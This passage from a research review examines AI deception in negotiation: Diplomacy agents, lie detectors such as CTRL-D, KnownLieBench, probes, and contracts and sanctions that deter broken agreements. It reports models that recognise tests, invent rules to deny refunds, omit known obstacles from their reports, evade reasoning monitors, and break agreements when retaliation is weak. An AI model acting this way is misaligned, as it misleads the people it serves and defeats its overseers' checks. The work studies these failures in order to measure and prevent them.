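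A negotiating agent could develop a trigger like this without anyone intending it. If its honesty training consisted of short conversations with cautious partners, the agent might be honest in those but revert to deception in a long game with a trusting ally. Tests in new situations can reveal this failure, but only if they happen to include one that triggers it.

### Models that recognise a test

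A model can also behave well because it has worked out that it is being tested. Schoen and colleagues found that their models recognised this more often after training. To see whether this awareness affected behaviour, they edited the models' written reasoning to add or remove it. Adding it reduced covert actions, and removing it increased them. They therefore could not rule out that awareness caused part of the improvement.

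Awareness seems more likely to have caused part of the drop than all of it. Suppose o3 never acts covertly when it suspects a test, and does so 13% of the time otherwise. For the overall rate to fall to 0.4%, it would have to suspect a test in about 97% of runs. That is possible, since a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

*Trilemma* offers some evidence that suspecting an evaluation has little effect on deception. Among 140 agents in its two main roles, the 41 that wrote that they suspected an evaluation deceived about as often as the rest and in similar ways. The sample is too small to exclude a modest effect. Schoen and colleagues provide better evidence about cause because they changed the suspicion itself, whereas *Trilemma* compared agents that happened to become suspicious with agents that did not.

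These problems can affect a developer's own tests. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that Saachi Jain, who leads safety work at OpenAI, said the model had done worse on two safety evaluations, which the report did not name. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that the company planned to investigate the cause, keep the same base model and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour.

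OpenAI launched the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026 (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). The safety report published with the model, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), has a section on "blocker deception". According to the card's summary, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, Sol, scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising evaluations, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

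This evidence shows that a model can score about the same on most alignment tests while getting worse at volunteering bad news. It doesn't establish that the model learned to replace false reports with silence, because the card's summary compares the new models with GPT-6 Astra, not with the shelved GPT-6.1, and many things besides honesty training may have changed between versions.

### Judging an offer by its consequences

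England could assess an offer from France without deciding whether France is sincere. It could instead ask how much it would lose by accepting if France then broke its word. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, built a detector called CTRL-D that does this with Cicero's value function, which estimates each player's future score. It works in four steps:

1. A parser turns a message into the orders it proposes for the recipient and the orders it promises from the sender.
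2. Cicero's model of play supplies the orders the recipient would otherwise have chosen.
3. The value function compares what happens if the recipient accepts or refuses, and if the sender keeps the promise or breaks it.
4. A small neural network combines the resulting scores with the text of the message and classifies the message as deceptive or not.

The detector uses three scores. Suppose France promises to keep its fleet in Brest and suggests that England send its own fleet to Norway. Let *b̂* be the orders France suggests to England, *b* England's original plan to guard the Channel, *â* the orders France promises, and *a* an attack on the Channel. The values *u* below are invented.

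| Score | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bait | England's gain from accepting if France keeps its word | *u*(England; *b̂*, *â*) − *u*(England; *b*, *â*) = 0.22 − 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Switch | England's loss if it accepts and France attacks | *u*(England; *b̂*, *â*) − *u*(England; *b̂*, *a*) = 0.22 − 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Edge | France's gain from England's acceptance if France attacks | *u*(France; *b̂*, *a*) − *u*(France; *b*, *a*) = 0.24 − 0.19 | 0.05 |

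All three are positive, so the offer is attractive, dangerous to accept, and profitable for France to betray.

The researchers tested CTRL-D on 1,000 messages from games between people, who had marked 80 of the messages as lies when they sent them. They compared it with Llama 3.1-8B, a language model that received the message, a summary of the board and Cicero's prediction of the sender's orders. In one version Llama judged directly whether the message was deceptive, and in the other it counted how many promised orders differed from the predicted ones. Precision is the share of flagged messages that were lies, and recall is the share of lies that the method flagged.

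| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL-D | 95.0% | 23.8% |
| Llama, direct judgement | 9.5% | 55.1% |
| Llama, counting mismatched orders | 14.7% | 6.5% |

CTRL-D flagged only 20 messages, 19 of which were lies, and missed 61 other lies. With so few flags, the 95% confidence interval for its precision runs from about 76% to 99%. Llama's direct judgement found more lies because it flagged 45.5% of all messages, but its precision was 9.5%, hardly better than the 8% that flagging at random would have given.

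Reviewers checked a sample of flagged proposals from Meta's larger archive of messages from Cicero and people against the sender's final orders. They confirmed 73% of CTRL-D's flags and 28% of those from Llama's order-counting version. This check identifies broken commitments, which were not necessarily lies.

In the first test's single false alarm, Germany proposed a plan to Russia and kept its word, though it could have gained by betraying Russia. The value function scored the opportunity for betrayal but could not measure whether Germany intended to take it. Such opportunities are common in the game, and a player who means to keep its word can make the same offer as one who plans to betray its ally later.

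### Whether value-based detection catches omission

As built, CTRL-D would catch very little omission. It works only on messages that propose specific orders, and 41 of the 61 lies it missed contained no orders that the parser could use. When the researchers corrected the parser's other mistakes by hand, recall rose only to 30%.

The labels are another obstacle because players applied them to messages they had sent, so they could not label a silence. Of the 17,289 messages in the full collection, players marked 842 as lies, and a keyword search classified only 24 of those as withholding information. A detector trained on these labels learns to recognise the omissions that players considered lies, which are probably a small share of all omissions.

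The scores are more promising than the detector. If France recommends Norway but makes no promise about Brest, the message may be true, but the edge score is still 0.05 because the move leaves England exposed. If researchers could record the agent's real plan, they would also no longer need to guess at *a*, and could calculate how much each partner lost by misjudging that plan, even if the agent had said nothing.

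### Honesty training for a customer-service agent

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) comes closest to measuring both lies and their consequences before and after honesty training. Its benchmark, KnownLieBench, has a language model handle customer complaints in which the company would rather not pay what it owes. The model first answers a neutral question about the customer's rights, and the researchers score its honesty only if it answers correctly. This rules out most cases where the model says something false because it doesn't know the truth. The model then receives private instructions that describe the company's financial interests but never mention lying, and talks to a simulated customer who can look up the policy. The software records whether the customer gets the refund.

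The same rate of lying did very different amounts of harm depending on how much the customer trusted the agent at the start. Across the 11 models that lied most under this pressure, lies appeared in about 38% of conversations whether initial trust was low or high. But only 18% of the lies succeeded with suspicious customers, compared with 58% with trusting ones. In most scenarios, a lie counted as successful if the customer failed to detect it and did not get what they were owed. Multiplying the averages gives a successful lie in roughly 7% of conversations with suspicious customers and 22% of those with trusting ones. An evaluation that only counted lies would have rated the two groups the same.

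The researchers also trained Llama-3.1-8B to be more honest. They had it generate many conversations and fine-tuned it on the good ones. In one version, a conversation counted as good if the customer got what they were owed. In the other, it counted as good if a language-model judge found no lie in it.

| Conversations selected for training | Lie rate before | Lie rate after | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
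|---|---|---|---|
| Customer got what they were owed | 51% | 40% | −11 (−18 to −3) |
| Judge found no lie | 47% | 45% | −2 (−11 to +6) |

Selecting conversations by what the agent did reduced lying more than selecting them by what it said. We would expect this if the lies served a plan to keep the money, since an agent that intends to pay the refund has no reason to invent a rule against it. The intervals overlap, though, so the difference could well be chance. The lie check was also less selective, since 70% of the generated conversations passed it and only 49% gave the customer what they were owed.

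One pair of transcripts shows a change of strategy. Before training, the model reasoned privately that it should avoid giving in to a customer's request, and then made up a rule that entitled her only to store credit. After training for the right outcome, it refunded her card without making a false statement. The researchers chose this pair as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such changes happened.

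The lies that remained may also have become more effective. Lies succeeded 41% of the time before training on conversations that the judge had passed as free of lies, and 76% of the time afterward. But the success rate also rose to 77% when the researchers selected conversations that did contain lies, so they don't attribute the increase to the honesty training itself. They measured these success rates in conversations without pressure from the company, so we can't combine them with the lie rates above to estimate how many customers lost money.

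The lie rate also excludes conversations in which the agent never mentions the refund. An agent can disclose the correct remedy and still lie in the same conversation. Among 15 models with saved transcripts, the agent told the customer about the correct remedy at some point in 33% of the conversations in which it lied.

### Signals inside the model

If a model's activations showed that it was planning to deceive someone, researchers could look for the plan directly instead of waiting for a situation that brings it out. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tried this with a game of hidden roles. Each model was given a transcript in which it secretly led one of two teams and the other players demanded to know which side it was on. If it told the truth, it would probably lose. All 38 models lied at least once, but some had only two attempts and others had 30, so the result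 is weak evidence of how often each model lies.

They then examined two models with sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's activations into thousands of separate features. Another language model had labelled the features according to the text that activates them. Features with labels such as "deception and manipulation" mostly stayed inactive while Gemma lied. In Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers turned more than 100 deception-related features up or down, but the model kept lying. The method worked for a simple topic, since adjusting a feature labelled as relating to bananas stopped the model from mentioning them.

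One feature, labelled as secrecy in interactions, did activate reliably. It could help detect omission, but the transcript was full of secret roles, so the feature may have responded to the subject of the game. A related experiment on insider trading has a similar weakness. The pattern across all the features, without labels, separated responses in which the model made the illegal trade from those in which it refused. But the features that differed most concerned things like trade execution and securities regulation, so they may have tracked the trade rather than any dishonesty about it. The researchers describe all these findings as preliminary.

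Later work suggests that training often changes what a model says while leaving information about the truth inside it. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check. Some of its models ended up giving the same verdict to every question, but a probe fitted before training could still tell from their activations which verdict was right. The paper also describes an experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues with models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. A probe for that kind of cheating, refitted after training, still separated cheating from honest code, but refitted probes for deception in general did much worse. The paper also summarises work by Fel and colleagues, who found that a probe can stay largely reliable even when developers use its score as a reward, provided that training cannot adjust the network directly through the probe.

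These experiments mostly follow models that became less honest, so they don't show what honesty training does to a hidden plan. Knowing the truth is also different from intending to deceive. An agent playing France represents its attack on England internally whether it plans to reveal the attack or conceal it, so a probe that finds the attack in both cases shows only that the agent knows its own orders.

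KnownLieBench reports a small pilot that used a method for decoding a model's activations into words. Qwen3.5-27B and Llama-3.1-8B received 16 short questions about whether a customer was entitled to something, with instructions either to answer honestly or to deny the entitlement. The signal for "yes" was about equally strong under both instructions when the customer finished asking, but weaker under the deceptive instruction when the model began its answer. The weaker signal may mean only that the model was about to write "no", and KnownLieBench does not interpret the signal as a belief or an intention.

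Testing a detector of deceptive intent requires models whose intentions are already known. *Did you lie?* (2026) trains 13 of these, with hidden behaviours such as avoiding or reinterpreting requests that could increase animal suffering. Each model discusses its behaviour in its written reasoning but denies it when asked. *Did you lie?* does not train any of these models against the lie detectors it tests, and calls this an important next step. Until someone does this, good results on these models may not hold for an agent that honesty training has taught to avoid detection.

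Written reflections are easier to read than activations, but like the private plans in the announcement games, they are only text the model produces. *Evolving Deception* (2026) used them to track competing agents that revised their strategies between rounds. When the researchers steered the agents towards honesty, about 90% of Qwen's reflections included a decision to stop deceiving. About 60% of Kimi's did, while about 30% still included a decision to deceive. The same intervention may therefore change one model's strategy much more than another's.

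### The missing experiment

None of these studies takes one negotiating agent, trains a copy of it to be honest, and measures what happens to the people who deal with each version. A Diplomacy agent would be a good subject for this experiment, because researchers can see what each partner lost on the board and what the agent did in its orders. The review *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) lists omission among the forms of deception that still need their own detection methods and benchmarks.

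The researchers would start with a language-model agent that both negotiates and chooses its own moves. One copy would receive honesty training and another the same amount of training on ordinary dialogue, so any difference between them would come from the honesty training. Both would play from the same saved positions, many of which would make it profitable to attack an ally. Their partners should include people, since simulated partners may be easier to fool, and should range from suspicious to trusting.

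Just before the orders are revealed, each partner would privately write down how likely they think the agent is to attack them. The researchers would also record the agent's planned orders whenever it sends a message. They could then score four things:

| Measure | How to score it |
|---|---|
| False statements | Compare each message with the plan recorded when the agent sent it |
| Partners' false beliefs | Compare the partner's forecast of the agent's orders with the orders it gave |
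| Partners' losses | Calculate how much better the partner would have done by anticipating those orders |
| Playing strength | Record the agent's own score |

If *a* is the agent's actual orders and *b* the partner's, the loss is

max over *b*′ of *u*(partner; *b*′, *a*) − *u*(partner; *b*, *a*)

Suppose England sends its fleet to Norway while France attacks the Channel, leaving England with 0.12. If England's best reply was to guard the Channel, which would have left it with 0.17, it lost 0.05 by misjudging France. The loss is the same whether France lied, misled England with true statements, changed its mind or said nothing. Players misjudge each other even without deception, so the useful figure is the difference in this loss between the two versions of the agent in the same positions. The researchers should count a loss as exploitation only if England's forecast shows that it did not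 expect the attack.

The researchers could also separate strategy from wording more directly by having the honesty-trained copy choose the orders while the other copy sees those orders and writes the messages, then swapping the roles. If partners lose less only when the honesty-trained copy chooses the orders, training has changed its strategy. If they lose less only when it writes the messages, its strategy is as hostile as before, but partners can defend themselves better.

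If the untrained agent exploited its partner in 30% of positions, the experiment would need only about 290 independent positions per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 20%. The positions should come from different games because turns from the same game are not independent.

Some positions should differ from anything in the honesty training, such as a final turn after which nobody can retaliate, or an ally who never asks about the agent's plans. The researchers could also train a probe on the agent's activations from before it commits to its orders. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) offers an example, using 1,500 recorded runs of an agent, half honest and half deceptive, as training data for predicting deception before the agent decides. The researchers would have to keep the probe out of the honesty training, as Cundy and Gleave advise for monitors.

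## Changing the incentive to deceive

Filters and lie detectors act on what an agent says. Another approach is to change what the agent gains by deceiving. If France would lose more than it gains by attacking England, France's planner will drop the attack, whatever France has written about it. Cicero's planner already attaches a small penalty to breaking its word, but other players can impose a much larger one by retaliating or by insisting on agreements that France cannot break. Developers can also change the objective an agent maximises in training, so that it gains nothing by misleading a partner.

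### Agreements that a program can check

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, studied agents that make formal agreements. The researchers, most of them at DeepMind, took agents trained to play a version of Diplomacy without messages and added a procedure for negotiating, without training them further. The agents exchange contracts instead of sentences. Each contract limits the orders that two players may give on the coming turn.

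Under the **Mutual Proposal** protocol, the only contract two players can make is peace, which takes effect if both propose it. A player breaks the peace by moving into a province the other occupies, entering or holding a supply centre the other owns, or helping another unit to do so.

Under the Propose-Choose protocol, each player may offer every other player a contract that fixes the orders for all of both players' units that turn. Each player then picks one contract from those it offered or received, and two players have an agreement only if they pick the same one. If a player offers a lopsided deal, the other player will probably choose a contract with someone else.

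The agents value a contract by simulating the next turn with and without it. In Propose-Choose they favour the contract with the highest value of

(*d*₁ − *d*₁⁰) × (*d*₂ − *d*₂⁰)

where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the two players' chances of winning under the contract, and *d*₁⁰ and *d*₂⁰ are their chances without it. Suppose France and England would each have a 14% chance without a deal. A contract that raises these to 18% and 17% scores 4 × 3 = 12, and one that raises them to 21% and 15% scores 7 × 1 = 7, so the agents prefer the more even deal.

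When agreements were binding, agents that could negotiate won more often than otherwise identical agents that could not. They won up to 2.49 times as often under Propose-Choose and up to 1.56 times as often under Mutual Proposal. The advantage grew with the number of players who could negotiate.

### Breaking agreements and punishing the breach

Kramár and colleagues then let agents break their contracts, as the rules of Diplomacy allow. They compared several designs.

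| Agent | After agreeing to a contract | After a partner breaks one |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline Negotiator | Keeps it | Carries on as before |
| Simple Deviator | Ignores it when choosing orders | Carries on as before |
| Conditional Deviator | Breaks it if that looks profitable, assuming the partner keeps it | Carries on as before |
| Binary Negotiator | Keeps it | Makes no more deals with that partner |
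| Sanctioning Agent | Keeps it | Acts to lower that partner's chance of winning |

Both kinds of deviator beat the Baseline Negotiators. Conditional Deviators did so overwhelmingly, winning two to three times as often.

The deviators negotiate exactly as the Baseline Negotiators do and differ only in how they choose their orders afterwards, so a filter on proposals could not tell the two apart. The experiment is a useful contrast to Cicero because the researchers changed the agents' moves and left their communication unchanged.

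A breach is also easy to observe. A contract is a list of permitted orders, so a program can compare it with the orders a player gave without interpreting messages or guessing intentions. The comparison therefore catches an ally who makes a promise sincerely and later breaks it, even though the promise would pass any check made when it was sent.

The Sanctioning Agent responds to a breach by choosing the orders that maximise

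*V*(own) − *α* × *V*(deviator)

where *V* is a player's estimated chance of winning and *α* is 1. Suppose one set of orders would leave the agent with a 15% chance and the deviator with 20%, while another would leave them with 13% and 10%. The first scores −5 and the second +3, so the agent gives up two points of its own to take ten from the deviator. Bachrach and Kramár (2022), in *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, call this "an opponent with a grudge". Human players seem to have thought Cicero was no such opponent, which may be why they lied to it more than to each other.

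Refusing further deals reduced the deviators' advantage considerably, although deviators could still win more often when few players did so. Retaliation worked better. When Sanctioning Agents outnumbered the deviators, a deviator won much less often than a Sanctioning Agent. Both types of defensive agent behaved exactly like Baseline Negotiators against players who had broken no contracts, so they kept the benefits of negotiating.

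### Waiting until punishment is weak

The deviators in those games broke contracts whenever they expected even a slight gain, which provoked retaliation early. Kramár and colleagues therefore built a Learned Deviator that keeps its contracts until two conditions hold. The immediate gain from a breach must exceed one threshold, and the strength of the players who might retaliate must fall below another. The researchers measured that strength as

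*ψ* = min(*V*(partner), 1 − *V*(deviator) − *V*(partner))

where the partner is the strongest player with whom the deviator has a contract, and the values are those expected after the breach. Suppose an attack would leave France with a 55% chance of winning and England with 10%. Then *ψ* is 0.10, and England can do little in return. At 45% for France and 50% for England, *ψ* is only 0.05, for a different reason. England would already be trying to stop its one serious rival, so France has little goodwill to lose.

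The researchers tried many pairs of thresholds in games against six Sanctioning Agents. The best pair gave the following results.

| | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Advantage in win rate over a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Average turn of the first breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Games won after a breach | 53.1% | 52.6% |

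An advantage of 1.7% is tiny. If every game had one winner, the Learned Deviator would win about 14.5% of games and each opponent about 14.3%. Each pair of thresholds had a little over 40,000 games, which implies a standard error of roughly 1.4 percentage points on the 1.7% advantage. The researchers also picked the best pair, so the true advantage may be close to zero. The agent waits until it is strong before it breaches a deal, so winning 53% of games after a breach does not show that the breach caused the wins.

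Punishment therefore changed how the agent treated its partners, which a message filter might not do. For most of the game, partners could safely rely on contracts with the Learned Deviator. But the few contracts it broke were those whose breach its partners were least able to withstand or punish, which a compliance rate of 99.8% doesn't show. The Learned Deviator could adjust only two thresholds, and an agent that could learn more freely might find better opportunities to break contracts.

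Repeated games show why the end of a game is dangerous. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use in *CoopEval*, two players earn 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 3 and leaves the other with nothing. Suppose a betrayed player defects for ever afterwards, and another round follows with probability *δ*. Then:

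- cooperating throughout is worth 2/(1 − *δ*)
- betraying the other player now is worth 3 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*)

Cooperation is worth more than betrayal if *δ* is above one half. At *δ* = 0.8, cooperation is worth 10 points and betrayal 7. In a round that both players know is the last, *δ* is 0, so betrayal is worth 3 points and cooperation 2. Tewolde and colleagues therefore call it crucial that players do not know when the game will end, but players do know this in Diplomacy leagues that stop at a fixed date.

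Punishment can also lapse because it lowers a Sanctioning Agent's own chances of winning, especially when many players break agreements. An agent free to learn might stop punishing, or start breaking contracts itself. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of Sanctioning Agents is only close to an equilibrium, so honest behaviour could erode over time. They suggest that repeated play against the same opponents, or a reputation system, might stabilise it. In their experiments, only the victim of a breach retaliates, and the other players keep dealing with the deviator.

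### Contracts and reputation among language models

*CoopEval* tests several such arrangements on language models. It uses four games in which each player can gain by exploiting the others, but all do better if all cooperate. Six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, were told to maximise their own points and played in every combination. The table shows what share of the possible gain from cooperation they achieved, first with all models equally common and then after a simulation in which higher-scoring models displaced the others.

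| Arrangement | How it works | Equal mix | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | One round, no further consequences | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | Same partner, whose recent moves are visible | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation | New partner each round, whose recent moves are visible | 32% | – |
| Extended reputation | As above, plus the records of the partner's own partners | 23% | – |
| Mediation | Players can hand their choice to a mediator with a published plan | 70% | 100% |
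| Contract | Players agree on payments that depend on their moves | 80% | 100% |

A contract works by changing the payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, suppose the players agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator pays the victim 2 points. The defector then gets 1 point instead of 3, and the cooperator gets 2 instead of 0. Each player does better by cooperating, whatever the other does, so neither has to trust the other.

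The models had to propose the contracts themselves and vote on them. They struggled most with a trust game, in which the first player gets 10 points for relying on a partner who shares and nothing for relying on one who doesn't. England is in a similar position when it leaves the Channel open. Between half and two thirds of most models' proposals would have made cooperation a stable choice in the trust game, compared with 83% of Claude's.

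Reputation did poorly, although in theory it can sustain cooperation just as well. The models reliably punished defection, defecting 80–100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. Agents therefore had little to gain from protecting a good reputation.

In *CoopEval*, software enforced the payments. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) finds that when language-model agents have to carry out contracts themselves, they break them when it is convenient. Forbidding breaches in the prompt, or giving agents an incentive to comply through repeated dealings, led to fewer breaches but often cut the agents' earnings substantially. The paper concludes that real institutions will have to enforce such contracts, because otherwise an agent's owner may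 profit by encouraging it to break them.

Some models seem to rely on enforcement more than trust. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Kirshner and colleagues in which models chose how to pay a worker. They often chose enforceable incentive contracts where human employers relied on the promise of a bonus. The paper also cites a study in which supplier contracts written in ordinary language led to both efficient agreements and opportunistic breaches.

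*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) has agents draft their own contracts, in forms ranging from formal code to ordinary language, and reports that agents without contracts do badly when their positions are unequal. A formal contract is easy to check but covers only what its terms can express. A contract in ordinary language could include a clause such as "warn me before you attack", but to check compliance, someone would have to establish what the other agent had been planning.

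### Giving no credit for influence

Contracts and sanctions leave an agent's goal alone and change what it costs to pursue that goal by deception. Ward, Everitt and colleagues looked for a goal that would not reward deception in the first place. In *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023) they define deception within a causal model of a game. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, set out the definition and test two remedies. One agent deceives another about a proposition if three conditions hold:

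- it intentionally causes the other agent's decision
- the other agent falsely believes the proposition
- it does not believe the proposition itself

The definition describes beliefs and intentions in terms of behaviour. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the statement was false. An agent intends an outcome if it would have been willing to follow a different policy had the outcome been certain anyway.

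In the paper's war game, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It defends or retreats, and a target then decides whether to attack. The target wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gets 2 points for not being attacked and 1 for the action that suits its type (defending if strong, retreating if weak).

If the signaller retreats only when weak, the target can tell when it is weak and attacks then. The signaller does better by always defending. The target then never attacks, because a defender is strong nine times in ten. A weak signaller that defends meets all three conditions for deception. It wants to prevent the attack, and it would have retreated if the target had been certain not to attack. It also sends no message, so a filter on messages would have nothing to check.

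In the causal graph, arrows run from each decision to whatever it affects. The signaller's action affects its score directly, because a suitable action earns a point, and indirectly, through the target's decision. A **path-specific objective** removes the arrow from the signaller's action to the target's decision during training. The last column below assumes that the target never attacks in training.

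| Signaller | Action | Score in the real game | Score with the arrow removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Retreat | 1 (attacked) | 3 |
| Weak | Defend | 2 (not attacked) | 2 |
| Strong | Retreat | 0 (attacked) | 2 |
| Strong | Defend | 3 (not attacked) | 3 |

A weak signaller gains a point by pretending to be strong in the real game but loses a point for it in training, so it learns to retreat when weak. In the real game, this honesty lowers its average score from 2.9 to 2.8, and the target chooses correctly every time instead of 90% of the time.

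The objective removes the credit for influencing the target truthfully as well as the profit from giving it false beliefs. Sahbane and colleagues show the effect in a second game. The signaller sees a number (0, 1 or 2) and sends a report, and the target bets on the number. One time in ten, the signaller would earn more if the target bet on a particular wrong number. Without any remedy, the signaller misreports on those occasions, so the target is right 90% of the time. With the arrow removed, no report earns the signaller anything, so it doesn't learn to send useful ones. The target then has to guess and is right a third of the time, which is worse than it did with the deceptive signaller.

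The second remedy, shielding, avoids this problem. Training starts from a policy (the rule by which the agent acts) that is known to be honest and looks for one that scores higher. Before the agent adopts a new policy, a program called the shield tests it for deception in every possible situation. The shield therefore tests the whole policy, whereas Cicero's filters test a single message. Shielding found the best honest policy in both games.

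These results come from two very small games and depend on strong assumptions. The researchers must know the causal graph, the games last one step, and the target's policy stays fixed, though a real partner would adapt. Shielding also needs an honest policy to start from and a list of every situation to test. According to Kramár and colleagues, Diplomacy has between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴ legal combinations of orders per turn, so a shield could test only a sample.

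*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), which introduced the method, aims to protect things that are easy to influence for the worse and hard to write a goal for, such as a person's political beliefs. It also assumes that accidental influence on them does little harm. The method is unsafe if this is false, because an agent with no incentive to influence them may still do so as a side effect.

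For Cicero, a path-specific objective would rule out the value filter, which ranks messages by how the recipient's response would affect Cicero's score. Playing France, Cicero would no longer have a reason to ask about Sweden rather than admit that it is attacking Belgium. It would also have no reason to ask Germany for support, and little reason to negotiate with Germany at all.

An objective that gives France no credit for influencing England's decisions would still give it no reason to warn England of an attack. In the war game, a weak signaller retreats because retreating itself earns a point. A warning earns France nothing directly, so France would be indifferent between giving one and staying silent. And if England had left Belgium open through its own mistake, France could still take it, since the objective only removes credit for causing England's decision.

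A penalty on false beliefs deals with the first of these gaps, because a seller in the house-showing experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues improves its score by correcting the buyer. The seller can still use the truth to persuade the buyer. Honesty may not be why the seller trained with this penalty scored lower at getting the buyer to visit, because a version trained only to get visits, with a different algorithm, did no better.

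The experiment treated each feature of the house as independent, which avoided the problem of buyers inferring one feature from another. Abdulhai and colleagues give the example of a seller who truthfully mentions many bathrooms, leading the buyer to wrongly infer that there are many bedrooms. A penalty catches this palter only if someone thinks to measure the buyer's belief about bedrooms.

### Broken promises and strategic omission

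All of these interventions can make agents less likely to make deceptive promises or to break them, but only some work on an agent that misleads by saying nothing.

| Intervention | Broken promises | Strategic omission |
|---|---|---|
| Binding agreement | Prevents them | Prevents the harm if the terms forbid the concealed move |
| Punishment for a breach | Deters them while retaliation is a threat | Deters the concealed move only if it breaks an agreement |
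| Reputation | Deters them if future partners learn of them and care | Can deter the concealed move, if the record includes harmful actions as well as breaches |
| No credit for influence | Removes the reason to make a false promise, but not the reason to abandon a sincere one | Removes the reason to conceal, but gives none to disclose |
| Penalty on false beliefs | Penalises a promise if the listener's belief in it proves false | Rewards disclosure, if someone can measure the belief and knows the truth |

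A binding peace contract restricts France's moves rather than its words, so it can protect England from an attack that France never mentions, but only if the terms forbid that attack. The peace contract in the experiments by Kramár and colleagues would forbid a surprise attack on an English army in Belgium. It would not stop France's fleet from entering an empty English Channel, because the Channel is not a supply centre. France could keep the contract, say nothing and still gain the position it wanted. A Propose-Choose contract could keep the fleet in Brest, but only for that turn.

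Reputation may cover more than contracts do, because a record of past actions can show that a player attacked an ally, whether or not it had promised peace. This works well in Diplomacy, where every order becomes public, but a buyer who never discovers a hidden defect can't report it. A record of attacks can also be unfair to a player who had good reason to attack, but recording only broken contracts would miss every attack that no contract covered.

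The tests with language models do not show how far these methods reduce omission. *CoopEval* measures cooperation, and its agents have little they could hide from one another. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, agents who break an announcement face no penalty beyond their payoff in the game. Researchers could easily add a fine and measure its effect, but this would not test omission, because the announcements are assigned and agents cannot stay silent. A suitable test would add contracts or sanctions to a game in which agents choose what to say and whether to speak.

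An agreement can also leave players outside it worse off. France and Germany can sign a contract to take Belgium together, keep every term and tell England nothing. Tewolde and colleagues warn that such cooperation can amount to collusion, and stronger enforcement would make it more reliable.
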